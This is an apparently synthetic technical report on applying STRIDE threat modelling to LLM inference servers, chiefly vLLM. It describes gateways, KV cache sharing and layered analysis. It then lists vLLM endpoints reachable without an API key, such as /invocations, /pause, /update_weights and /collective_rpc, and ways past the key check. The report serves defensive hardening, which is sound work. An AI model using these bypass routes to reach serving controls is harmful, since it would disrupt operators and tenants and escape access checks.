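# Threat modelling and hardening of LLM inference servers with STRIDE

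## What is an LLM serving stack, and what does STRIDE ask about it?

A large language model (LLM) is stored on disk as very large files of numbers called weights. An inference server is the program that loads these weights onto graphics processors (GPUs), accepts requests over a network, runs them through the model and sends back text. The LLM serving stack is everything between a client's request and the model's answer: the inference server, the gateway in front of it, the files it loads and the machines it runs on.

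Threat modelling means working out from a system's design what an attacker could do to it. Hardening means preventing those attacks, or at least making them harder. STRIDE is a checklist for threat modelling, named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An engineer goes through the system part by part and asks how each threat could arise there. The questions are generic, so most of the work is understanding the system well enough to answer them.

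### vLLM and its alternatives

The main case here is vLLM, an open-source inference server that came out of the University of California, Berkeley. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) calls it the most widely used open-source inference engine. Luu, who works at Inferact, a company that helps develop vLLM, reports that in July 2026 it had more than 86,000 GitHub stars, 5.6 million monthly installs through Python's package manager and 2.5 million monthly downloads of its container images. These figures don't show how many servers are live, because install counts include test machines and repeat downloads.

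vLLM has aimed for a release every two weeks since November 2025. Its home page, *The High-Throughput and Memory-Efficient inference and serving engine for LLMs*, listed version 0.33.0 as the newest in early November 2026, with 927 changes from 389 contributors. But many companies get vLLM inside another vendor's product, which can contain a much older version. Red Hat's *Version 3.4.0 release notes* for its AI Inference product list vLLM 0.18.0, and 0.13.0 in the preview image for Google's TPU chips. When a vLLM release fixes a flaw, operators of such products therefore have to find out which version their product contains and whether the vendor has added the fix to it.

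SGLang is vLLM's closest open-source rival, and NVIDIA has its own engine, TensorRT-LLM. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving* shows that Dynamo, a framework for running inference across many GPUs, works with any of the three. LMDeploy is another data-centre server, while people mostly use llama.cpp and Ollama to run models on a laptop or a single machine. The path below is much the same in all the data-centre servers, though their designs differ in detail.

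### The path of one request

When a customer types a question into a company's chat assistant, the assistant's code sends an HTTP request containing the conversation so far, the name of a model and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. In a careful deployment, this request first reaches a gateway, a kind of reverse proxy (a server that stands in front of another and decides which requests reach it). The gateway checks who is calling, counts what they use and picks a server. An ordinary web gateway can do this, but some are now made for LLMs. *Serving PyTorch LLMs at Scale* (Liu and Ayoub) presents one as part of llm-d, an open-source serving stack. In November 2026 the vLLM blog announced another, Kinference, which can limit traffic by tokens and track the use of each tenant (a customer who shares the server with others). A gateway is optional, since vLLM can answer HTTP requests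 without one.

vLLM's API server process sits behind the gateway. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, it reads the HTTP request, loads any images or other media, and turns the text into tokens, which are whole-number codes for words or pieces of words. It then sends the request to a second process, the engine core, through a messaging library called ZMQ. If several engine cores are running, the API server picks the one with the lowest load. In the August 2025 code that Gordic describes in *Inside vLLM*, the load is the number of running requests plus four times the number of waiting requests.

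The engine core contains the scheduler. Our customer's request joins a waiting queue, and the engine processes it in a loop of short steps. In each step, the scheduler selects some requests, the GPUs run the model once over all of them, and the engine appends the new tokens to the answers. The scheduler selects requests already under way before those still waiting.

The model first processes the whole prompt in a phase called prefill, which produces the first token of the answer. During the next phase, decoding, each further pass through the model adds one token per request (slightly more with some techniques). Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while decoding mostly keeps its memory busy, because the GPU has to read all the model's weights to produce one token per request. A very long prompt could take up a whole step, so vLLM can split prefill into chunks and spread them over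 several steps.

vLLM turns each new token back into text, and the API server can stream it to the customer straight away, which is why chat answers appear word by word. Generation ends when the model produces its end marker, when the answer reaches its length limit, or when a stop phrase chosen by the client turns up.

### What requests share on the GPU

Reading all the weights to produce one token for one customer wastes much of an expensive chip's capacity. Inference servers therefore process requests in batches, so that each read serves many customers and the cost per token falls. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a decoding GPU needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to make full use of its memory bandwidth. Early servers used static batches, in which a new batch could not start until every answer in the previous one had finished. Sexton (2026) explains in *Serving models at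 scale with vLLM* that with continuous batching, when one request finishes, a waiting request takes its place in the next pass.

Gordic explains that vLLM joins all the requests in a step end to end into one long sequence. Position numbers and attention masks then keep each request from drawing on the tokens of the others. This matters for security because the engine handles different customers' requests in the same process, so the operating system's process isolation does not separate them. Their separation depends on vLLM applying the positions and masks correctly.

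The same goes for the KV cache. To produce a token, the model compares it with every earlier token in the conversation, and for this it needs two sets of numbers per earlier token, a key and a value, at each of its layers. These do not change once the model has worked them out, so the server keeps them. The store is large. Gordic gives the size of a block, which holds 16 tokens by default, for one layer:

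2 × 16 × (key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number)

For a model with 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers, the key-value cache takes 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, or 65,536 bytes for 16 tokens. With 32 layers, each token takes 131,072 bytes, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes about 13 gigabytes. The GPU may have 80 gigabytes, and the weights may already occupy most of that.

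vLLM's original contribution was managing this memory well. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) applied paging, a technique from operating systems, to the cache. The cache is split into small blocks that can sit anywhere in GPU memory, and the server allocates and frees them as requests arrive and finish. This raised throughput to two to four times that of the best systems of the time. Blocks also make prefix caching easy. If two requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions to its assistant, the second can reuse the first one's blocks and skip that part of prefill. vLLM does this by default, and identifies matching blocks by a hash, a short fingerprint of their contents.

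One server can offer many customers their own variants of a model by holding a single shared copy of the base model and many LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. Two requests in the same batch may need different adapters, and the same text produces different cache contents under each.

Many models do not fit on one GPU. The *Architecture Overview* describes a model with 405 billion parameters, or about 810 gigabytes of weights, split across sixteen 80-gigabyte GPUs so that each loads roughly 50 gigabytes. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several GPUs, usually within one machine, where the connections are fastest. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers to different GPUs or machines. Data parallelism runs complete copies of the model side by side. These arrangements quickly increase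 the number of processes that have to communicate with one another. For example, running four copies of a model on two GPUs each takes 17 processes.

Some operators run prefill and decoding on separate machines because the two strain the hardware differently. Meta serves large-scale traffic this way, according to the PyTorch project. The KV cache, which is derived directly from what customers typed, then has to cross a network for every conversation, whereas in a single-GPU server it stays on the card.

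### Why this is not an ordinary web service

Web servers also take requests from strangers, and most of what people know about protecting them applies to LLM inference servers, but three things do not carry over well.

Requests to an LLM server vary widely in how much work they take. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that one commercial platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026. Prompts ran from about 100 to 100,000 tokens and answers mostly from 10 to 1,000. Some requests finished in under a second, while others took tens of seconds. The wait for the first token depended mainly on prompt length, and the total time depended mainly on answer length. Other platforms will have a different mix, but when prompt lengths vary a thousandfold, the usual web defence of capping requests per minute does very little to limit the load a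 client can create.

Sharing is the second. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a tool that sends timed sequences of overlapping requests to vLLM and SGLang and looks for faults. Every request was valid, and the attacker had only a normal client's access. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities (their breakdown by type adds up to 13), and developers confirmed 10. In one, a request picked up stale KV cache from another, and the server returned the other request's value as the answer. This shows that the server's bookkeeping for shared state can fail without an error message. Each test ran for eight hours on a very small model, so the results don't show how often this happens in production.

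An attacker who breaks into a GPU host usually finds more than they would on a small web server. The host holds the model weights, which may be a company's main product or may have been fine-tuned on confidential data. It often also has credentials for the model store and the cloud account, because it has to download the weights. The GPU time is itself worth stealing.

### STRIDE's six questions

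Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE on 1 April 1999 in *The Threats To Our Products*, an article for Microsoft's product teams. It appeared in an internal journal and was not public for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. Kohnfelder and Garg wanted teams to look for threats while a product was still being designed, and they distinguished three terms that people often confuse. A threat is something harmful that might happen, such as one tenant reading another's prompt. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes the threat possible, such as a server wrongly reusing a cache block. An attack is what someone does to exploit the weakness.

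Security engineers pair each category with the property that it violates. The definitions below follow the 1999 text; the examples come from model serving.

| Category | Property it violates | What happens | Example in model serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Someone passes as another user or machine | A stranger sends requests with a customer's stolen API key |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes data without permission, in storage or on the way | An intruder swaps a model file on shared storage |
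| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | Five teams use one API key, and the logs cannot tell them apart |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone sees information that is not for them | A tenant's answer contains part of another tenant's prompt |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone makes the system unusable for others | One costly request stalls everyone else's answers |
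| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Someone gains rights beyond those they should have | A client who may only send prompts gets to run code on the host |

Some of the 1999 examples still apply. Under information disclosure, Kohnfelder and Garg describe a file system that gives a new file the disk blocks of an old one without clearing them, which leaks the old data. The flaw that Zhao and colleagues found is nearly the same, with KV cache blocks in place of disk blocks. Kohnfelder and Garg also acknowledge that some denial-of-service threats are very hard to prevent, and accept that a team might reasonably leave some of them unaddressed if it identifies them and gives its reasons. That advice suits inference servers, where a legitimate request that needs a lot of compute can look identical to an abusive one.

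STRIDE's categories overlap. Microsoft acknowledged in *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* that the scheme is not a rigorous classification, since a successful elevation of privilege can also lead to tampering. The stale-cache flaw also fits two categories, because it discloses one customer's data and corrupts another customer's answer. It matters little which row such a flaw goes in, as long as somebody notices both effects.

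A serving stack can fail in all six STRIDE categories while the model behaves exactly as its makers intended, so finding those failures requires examining the stack itself. An early application of STRIDE to AI by the security company Sophos dealt largely with the model, covering poisoned training data, inputs crafted to cause errors, and prompts that bypass the model's rules. This report instead examines six layers of the stack: edge, request processing, engine, inter-node links, artefacts (model files, caches and packages) and host.

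A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an identifier for one flaw in a public register, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage that does. The score does not reflect how likely an attack is or whether a particular deployment uses the flawed feature.

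## How is a deployment divided into layers and examined one layer at a time?

A threat model has to answer four questions, which *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) credits to the security engineer Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough. STRIDE helps only with the second. To answer the first, the team lists the assets it wants to protect, draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, and marks where data passes between parts that it trusts to different degrees. The team then asks STRIDE's questions about each part, ranks the threats it finds, and for each one either assigns a control or accepts the threat.

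### An example deployment

A hypothetical firm sells access to one large open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. It runs the model on vLLM for two customers, a law firm and an insurer. Like the 405-billion-parameter model described earlier, this one needs sixteen GPUs, so a single copy spans two machines (nodes) with eight each. The model accepts images as well as text. A customer can attach an image or give a web address from which the server fetches it. A gateway in front of vLLM holds one API key per customer. The firm has left prefix caching on.

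The firm's assets are the customers' prompts and answers, the GPU time, the credentials on the two nodes, its ability to keep answering requests, and the model. Since anybody can download the weights, the firm would lose little if someone copied them, but it could lose both customers if someone altered them. A firm that had fine-tuned the model on private records would have to worry about copying too.

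The next step is the data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems that the firm does not control or that act on the system from outside. Here they are the two customers, the websites that host images, the site the model came from, and the firm's own engineers. Processes handle the data, and they include the gateway, the API server, the engine core, and the worker program that drives each GPU. The data stores are the gateway's list of keys, its access log, the weights on shared storage, and the KV cache in GPU memory. Data flows are the arrows between these elements.

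Then the firm marks its trust boundaries. One runs between the customers and the gateway, another between the gateway and vLLM, a third between the API server and whatever website a customer's image URL points to, and a fourth between the model's download site and the shared storage. The boundary between the two customers is harder to draw because their requests share a batch and a KV cache inside the engine, so it runs through a process and a data store rather than along a network connection.

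The placement of boundaries strongly affects what the analysis covers. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) model a medical assistant that runs a pre-trained model on its owner's machines. They generally treat components inside a boundary as trusted and examine the flows that cross it. If our firm followed that rule and drew one boundary around its whole data centre, the analysis would miss the traffic between the two nodes and everything the customers share in the engine.

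Written assumptions matter for the same reason. Nagaraja and Bahsi rely on the supplier's service agreement to cover tampering at the model's source, but an open-weight model from a public site usually comes without one. The security consultant GTKlondike, in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, draws the model as a single box, ignores denial of service and puts conventional software flaws out of scope. Those choices make sense for someone building a chatbot on top of a model, but they would exclude most of the threats to an inference server.

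### Six layers and five attackers

Even a small diagram produces many questions, so it helps to group the elements into layers and finish each layer before starting the next.

| Layer | What belongs to it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Whatever clients connect to first, and the check on who they are | The gateway, its key list and its access log |
| Request processing | Reading requests, fetching and decoding media, turning text into tokens | The API server, including image downloads |
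| Engine | Scheduling requests, managing the KV cache, running the model | The engine core and sixteen GPU workers |
| Inter-node links | Messages between machines, and the ports that carry them | Traffic between the two nodes |
| Artefacts | Model files, caches on disk, software packages | The weights on shared storage and the vLLM container image |
| Host | The operating system, drivers, container runtime and credentials | The two nodes and the cloud credentials on them |

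A request passes through the edge, request processing and engine layers in that order, and the other three layers support that path. An attacker who gets through one layer usually starts the next with more access, which is a reason to examine each layer as if the previous one had already failed.

Artefacts get their own layer, even though the files sit on the host's disks, because the people who can corrupt them are mostly outside the firm and methods designed for AI systems tend to neglect them. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three such methods to one company's system for reading customer emails and writing market reports. The methods identified different threats, and all gave limited help with the software supply chain.

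"Can someone read this?" is hard to answer without saying who. Five attackers cover most cases:

- An anonymous internet user has no key, and can reach only what the firm exposes, on purpose or by mistake.
- A paying tenant has a valid key and can send any request the API accepts. From the law firm's point of view, the insurer is in this position, and so is anyone who has broken into the insurer's systems.
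- Someone on the internal network controls another machine in the data centre and can try ports that the gateway hides from the internet.
- The supplier of a model or package may never connect to the firm at all. The firm downloads the supplier's file and runs it.
- An insider, such as an operations engineer, already has legitimate access to the hosts or the logs.

The language model could arguably count as a sixth attacker. nccdavid (2024) argues in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that designers should treat it as a potential one and deny it any access they would deny a hostile person. This is good advice when a model can call tools or query databases, because a user's prompt may cause it to misuse them. The model in the example has no tools and only produces tokens, which the server returns as text. The danger is therefore mainly to the customer's application, which has to treat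 that text as untrusted. A model file that runs code while loading is a separate problem that comes under the supplier.

### One part at a time, or two

In STRIDE-per-element, the analyst visits every element in the diagram and checks only the threat categories that apply to its type. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) gives the usual mapping. The analyst checks external entities for spoofing and repudiation; data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and processes for all six categories. For each pairing of element type and threat category, Microsoft's method supplies a tree of more specific threats to check.

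The example has five external entities, four kinds of process and four data stores, which gives 10 + 24 + 12 = 46 questions, not counting those about data flows. Drawing each of the sixteen GPU workers separately would add another 90, nearly all of them repeats. STRIDE therefore allows reduction, in which the analyst examines one element on behalf of all similar ones. Reduction is safe only if the elements are similar. For instance, eight of the workers receive their data over a network from the other node, so the inter-node links need their own examination.

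Applying the mapping takes judgement. Nagaraja and Bahsi classed the LLM as a process rather than a data store, because the mapping does not assign spoofing or elevation of privilege to data stores. The diagram of a serving stack should avoid this choice by showing the weights on disk as a data store and the running engine as a process. Nagaraja and Bahsi also consider repudiation for data stores, which the 2015 mapping omits. That makes sense for the access log, since it is the evidence in any dispute.

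STRIDE-per-interaction examines pairs of elements and the flow that joins them. For example, the gateway may check keys correctly and the API server may answer requests correctly, but examining them as a pair also means asking how the API server verifies that a request came through the gateway. If any machine on the internal network can connect to the API server directly, an attacker on that network can skip the key check.

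Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested per-element and per-interaction STRIDE on teams of master's students in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*. Per-element teams found 62% of the threats in the system and per-interaction teams found 49%, a statistically significant difference. The per-interaction teams may have found fewer because their mapping is longer and harder to use. This suggests using per-element STRIDE for the first pass over each layer, especially with inexperienced analysts, and then per-interaction STRIDE for the flows that cross a trust boundary.

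### The edge, worked through

The table shows the method applied to the first layer, with one threat per category. A full analysis would list several threats per category and note which controls the firm already has.

| Question | What could happen at the edge | Attacker | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone finds the law firm's key in a public code repository and sends requests as the law firm | Anonymous internet user | Keys that expire and that the firm can cancel quickly; limits on where each key works |
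| Tampering | Someone between a customer and the gateway alters prompts or answers on the way | Anyone who controls part of the network path | Encrypted connections, with the client checking the gateway's certificate |
| Repudiation | The insurer disputes a bill for 40 million tokens, and the log cannot settle it | Paying tenant | A log of key, time, source address and token count that the gateway can add to but not change |
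| Information disclosure | The access log contains whole prompts, and an engineer with no reason to see them reads them | Insider | No prompt text in routine logs; few people with access to the rest |
| Denial of service | Someone opens thousands of connections and never completes a request | Anonymous internet user | Connection limits and time-outs |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer's client reaches an administrative function that only engineers should be able to use | Paying tenant | A gateway that forwards a short list of permitted paths and refuses all others |

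Some controls address more than one threat. Encrypting the connection prevents both tampering and eavesdropping, and checking the certificate makes it much harder for an impostor to pose as the gateway. Other controls conflict with each other. Logging full prompts would help to settle the insurer's bill, but it creates the disclosure threat in the next row. Counting tokens without keeping the text is enough to settle the bill.

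The firm then ranks the six threats by how easily an attacker could carry out each one and how much harm it would do. It might put the administrative function first, because one wrong rule in the gateway opens it to every customer. The leaked key could come second, because keys leak easily but a spending limit caps the damage. Tampering drops to the bottom once the firm has encrypted the connections. Another firm could reasonably rank them differently. If the gateway accepted connections only over private lines from the two customers, for instance, the anonymous internet user would disappear from the table.

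Published severity scores need the same adjustment. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM-based systems, scores token wasting higher in a scenario where the attacker needs no privileges than in one where the attacker needs high privileges.

Considering risk from the start may also work better than ranking a finished list of threats. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compares two approaches in two industrial case studies. People using eSTRIDE, a variant that puts risk first, found no more threats in the same time, but found twice as many high-priority ones.

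Going through the cells one by one seems to improve the controls people propose. In the third year of Scandariato and colleagues' study, students wrote security requirements before and after a STRIDE analysis. At first, they assumed that some form of login existed. After the analysis, they asked for sessions that time out, protection for passwords in transit, and a way for customers to check that they were talking to the real system. This was a side observation on four teams, and the students had also spent longer with the system by then, so STRIDE may not explain all of the improvement.

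### How many threats do people find?

Scandariato and colleagues ran the first study to measure STRIDE's accuracy. Teams of master's students analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, and two security experts marked their reports against Microsoft's catalogue of threats. In the first two years, the average team worked for about 25 person-hours. It reported 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39. Two later experiments used a home-monitoring system.

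| Study | Participants | Share of reported threats that were correct (precision) | Share of existing threats found (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students in 10 teams | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students in 4 teams | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | 14 teams | about 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | 13 teams | about 60% | 49% |
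| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 12 teams | 40% | not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 10 teams | 43% | not measured |

The last two rows come from *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022). The study's 45 students worked mostly in pairs for about two hours, and the difference between the variants was not statistically significant.

A student team using STRIDE misses roughly a third to two thirds of the threats, at least when the marker has a list to check against. The 2015 recall figure is probably too high for inference servers, because Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in the catalogue and applied to the system. A catalogue from before LLMs has no entry for a KV cache shared by two customers, so a team could score 100% without ever considering that threat.

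Teams also varied widely around these averages. In the first two years of the 2015 study, one team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found 8 and missed 52. The first team also reported the most wrong threats, fifteen. In a security review, those extra wrong threats are worth accepting, because removing one takes minutes, while a missed threat may stay in the system for years. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more correct threats, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

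In the 2015 study, teams missed more denial-of-service threats than threats of any other kind, almost three times as many as they found. They gave about as many wrong answers as right ones for repudiation. In both later experiments, students reported fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of other kinds. The weak results for denial of service and elevation of privilege matter for inference servers, because the uneven cost of requests makes denial of service unusually easy and elevation of privilege can give an attacker the whole host.

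These participants were all students. Professionals who know their own system may do better, but the results still support having at least two people analyse each layer independently and then merge their lists.

### Can a language model fill in the table?

A language model can produce a complete STRIDE table in seconds. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5. They gave it diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately vulnerable applications, and an expert checked how many of the 70 known flaws its threats covered. ThreMoLIA covered 65, and Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in one application's AI customer support.

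The 65 somewhat overstates ThreMoLIA's performance, because for the larger application it combines the output of two configurations that had extra documentation. With only a diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of that application's 63 flaws, still clearly ahead of Microsoft's tool, which covered 35. A bigger limitation is that Adamov and colleagues did not count irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would score very well but leave the engineer with hundreds of rows to read. The two applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk.

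Published results are weaker for the narrower task of sorting threats into categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on assigning threats against 5G phone networks to STRIDE categories, and the best accuracy was 72%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so current models probably do better.

A generated table is useful as a second analysis, but somebody still has to check the diagram it is based on. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) recalls a student on a training course who called an LLM's diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries.

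### Which category does a threat belong to?

Some of the apparent error in these studies may be disagreement about labels. Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if a team had found it in the right place but put it in the wrong category. That rule is strict because STRIDE's categories overlap, and published tables for AI systems show that experts easily disagree about which category applies.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that gets a model to ignore its instructions, can fit several STRIDE categories. Sophos's application of STRIDE to AI lists it under spoofing and tampering in a table, but under spoofing and information disclosure in the accompanying text. All three are defensible because the attacker's text is presented as an instruction from someone with authority, it changes what the system does, and the attacker usually wants information. *LLM in the Middle* allows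 several STRIDE categories per threat, which removes the need to choose between them.

The STRIDE label matters as little for finding threats here as it did for the stale-cache flaw. Shostack describes PHANTOM-B, a STRIDE-like list for LLMs, as prompts to get people thinking, and warns that a threat they find may not fit neatly under one heading. STRIDE works best when used the same way. Labels do matter when counting threats per category or comparing two tools, but such counts may be unreliable unless the same person assigned all the labels.

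In the example, prompt injection falls mostly outside the serving stack. The server is supposed to deliver the customer's text to the model unchanged, and it does so even when the text is hostile.

### Failures that need several requests

A worse limitation is that examining elements singly or in pairs can miss faults that depend on the order of events, because the diagram shows only where data goes. Zhao and colleagues' stale-cache fault, for instance, arose only from the way valid requests overlapped. An analyst working through the diagram element by element would ask whether one customer could read another's data in the KV cache, but would probably answer no, because only the engine reads the cache and it checks a hash before reusing a block.

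It helps here to list, next to the diagram, rules that must hold for any sequence of requests. In the example, one rule would be that nothing in the insurer's prompts may change the content of the law firm's answers. Another would be that when a client cancels a request, the engine frees that request's cache blocks exactly once. Engineers can then test these rules with large numbers of overlapping requests. STRIDE is still useful for deciding which rules to write, since each category corresponds to a property that somebody could violate.

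### What other frameworks add

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, based on real-world observations. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes it. An analyst can use STRIDE to consider whether somebody could tamper with the model file, then use ATLAS to look up how attackers have done so. Nagaraja and Bahsi used ATLAS to fill in their STRIDE cells, but had to supplement it with two entries from the Top 10 for LLM applications published by OWASP, a software-security foundation, and with conventional attacks such as eavesdropping. For the example firm, ATLAS would be most useful in the artefacts layer, where Microsoft's older threat trees contain little about models.

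LINDDUN is a privacy framework named for linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Only disclosure overlaps directly with STRIDE. Linkability, for example, means that someone could tell that two anonymous prompts came from the same person, which is possible without a break-in. Non-repudiation is a threat in LINDDUN but a property to protect in STRIDE. Both treatments are valid, because a log that proves which lawyer sent which prompt is useful in a billing dispute but bad for a client who had reason to expect confidentiality. A firm that handles legal or medical text should apply LINDDUN as well as STRIDE to its logs and caches.

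MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides systems of AI agents into seven layers, only one of which is the infrastructure that runs the models. SecureFlag's *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists it among the frameworks that emerged specifically for AI risks, arguing that STRIDE assumes code that behaves consistently. That argument applies to an agent that chooses its own next step, but much less to a gateway, a scheduler or a file loader, which are ordinary programs. Shostack rates MAESTRO's learning effort as very high and did not evaluate how distinct or detailed its threats are. The example firm has no agents, so it would get little from MAESTRO until one of its customers connected the model to tools.

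Shostack keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole and uses PHANTOM-B for the parts that call an LLM. PHANTOM-B's eight prompts include hallucination, bias, over-reliance on the model, and "missing security engineering", a catch-all for conventional failures that an LLM project introduces or makes worse. Nearly every threat in the edge table would fall under that last heading.

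## Who can call a vLLM server, and what does its API key protect?

vLLM is a web server and answers any machine that can open a connection to its port. Such a machine can bypass the example firm's gateway, although the edge analysis assumed that every request passes through it. An operator can require a key by starting the server with the `--api-key` flag or by setting the `VLLM_API_KEY` environment variable. But vLLM's *Security* page warns operators not to rely on the key alone, because many sensitive functions on the same server work without it.

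### How vLLM checks the key

An HTTP request names a path, such as `/v1/chat/completions`, and each path that the server recognises leads to one function, called an endpoint. The client sends its key in a header, a labelled line that accompanies the request. vLLM checks the key only if the path begins with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. If the key doesn't match the operator's, vLLM refuses the request with status code 401 before it reaches the endpoint.

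Some endpoints must work without a key. A load balancer, for example, calls `/health` every few seconds to check that the server is alive. But vLLM requires a key only for a short list of path prefixes and leaves every other endpoint open. If a developer adds an endpoint outside those prefixes, anyone who can reach the port can call it until somebody extends the list to cover it.

A key issued for chat also works on every other guarded path, including `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, which loads a new LoRA adapter. vLLM keeps that endpoint off unless the operator changes two settings, and advises restricting it to administrators. If an operator turns it on and gives customers the vLLM key, every customer can load adapters.

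### What each group of endpoints allows

The table sorts the main endpoints by what a caller could do with them.

| Endpoints | Key needed | When they exist | What a caller can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/v1/chat/completions`, `/v1/completions` | Yes | By default | Use the model |
| `/inference/v1/generate` | Yes | With `--enable-scale-out` or `--tokens-only` | Use the model |
| `/invocations`, `/pooling`, `/classify`, `/score`, `/rerank` | No | By default | Use the model |
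| `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/scale_elastic_ep` | No | When the model generates text | Stop or disrupt everyone's requests |
| `/update_weights` | No | When the model generates text | Change the model's weights |
| `/version`, `/load`, `/metrics` | No | By default | Learn the version, how busy the server is and the state of its KV cache |
| `/tokenizer_info` | No | With `--enable-tokenizer-info-endpoint` | Read the chat template, which may contain private instructions |
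| `/collective_rpc`, `/server_info`, `/sleep` | No | With `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1` | Call the engine's internal functions, read its settings or put it to sleep |

The `/invocations` endpoint is the most direct way around the API key. It lets vLLM run on SageMaker, Amazon's hosting service for models, and leads to the same functions as the guarded `/v1` endpoints. A stranger who can reach the port can therefore get answers without the key, which is a spoofing threat. The firm's log will also contain no key to connect the calls to anyone, which is a repudiation threat.

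Abusing the control endpoints takes no skill. One call to `/pause` stops generation for both the law firm and the insurer. `/update_weights` is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly sends new weights to the server, so misusing it could be more serious because it would mean tampering with the model while it runs. However, vLLM describes the equivalent function on another port as starting "configured" weight updates, which suggests that it does little on a server that nobody has set up for training. The example firm has no use for the endpoint either way, so it has no reason to leave it reachable.

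`/collective_rpc` is the most dangerous endpoint on the list because it lets a caller run arbitrary methods on the engine. It appears only in development mode, so an attacker will find it in production if an engineer turned that mode on for debugging and the setting was deployed. To prevent this, a deployment script should not start a production server if `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` is set.

Plugins can add endpoints. vLLM loads an endpoint plugin only if the operator names it, but a loaded plugin can register any path. Paths outside the four prefixes have no key check unless the plugin adds one. A plugin can also register a path that vLLM already uses, such as one under `/v1`, and silently replace the original function, because vLLM does not yet detect such conflicts.

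### The documentation against the running code

vLLM's API key now protects more paths than it used to. For version 0.16, vLLM's *Security* page listed `/v1` as the only protected prefix and `/inference/v1/generate` as unprotected. vLLM had added `/v2` and `/inference` to the protected prefixes by version 0.26, and it added `/cohere` later. The page did not always keep up with the code. In September 2026, it listed `/inference/v1/generate` as protected but further down still described it as a way to bypass the key. The contradiction was gone by late October.

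Over the same period, the page's list of open control endpoints grew from three to nine, though some of the six additions may be older endpoints it had left out. Either way, an operator who runs an old version but reads the newest page will misjudge what is open. For example, Red Hat's product includes vLLM 0.18.0, which falls somewhere between the two sets of rules.

A small experiment shows what the rule means in practice. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, took the file that checks keys in vLLM 0.33.0, left it unmodified and set a key. Requests without the key then gave these results, first with nothing in front and then with nginx, a common reverse proxy, forwarding only permitted paths:

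| Request without a key | Key check alone | With nginx in front |
|---|---|---|
| `/v1/chat/completions` | 401 (refused) | Not reported |
| `/invocations` | 200 (answered) | 404 (not found) |
| `/metrics` | 200 (answered) | 404 (not found) |

Chaudary had no GPU, so the endpoints behind the key check were stand-ins that returned a fixed reply. The result proves that the check lets the requests through, but not that a full server would have run the model. It almost certainly would have, because vLLM's source code connects `/invocations` to the ordinary inference functions, and its documentation describes the same connection.

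Version 0.35.0, from December 2026, fixed another way to bypass the check, through `--root-path`, a setting for servers behind a proxy under a longer address. Local Model Watch's *vllm v0.35.0リリース* (2026) counts the fix among 24 security-related changes. The release also adds a health check at `/health_generate`, a path that begins with none of the four prefixes of version 0.33.0. This endpoint may well be harmless, but because upgrades can add such paths, operators should repeat Chaudary's requests after each one, using the full list of endpoints for their version.

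### CVE-2026-48746: a way past the key on guarded paths

Attackers could also bypass the API key on the paths it was supposed to protect. This vulnerability, CVE-2026-48746, affected every vLLM version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0.

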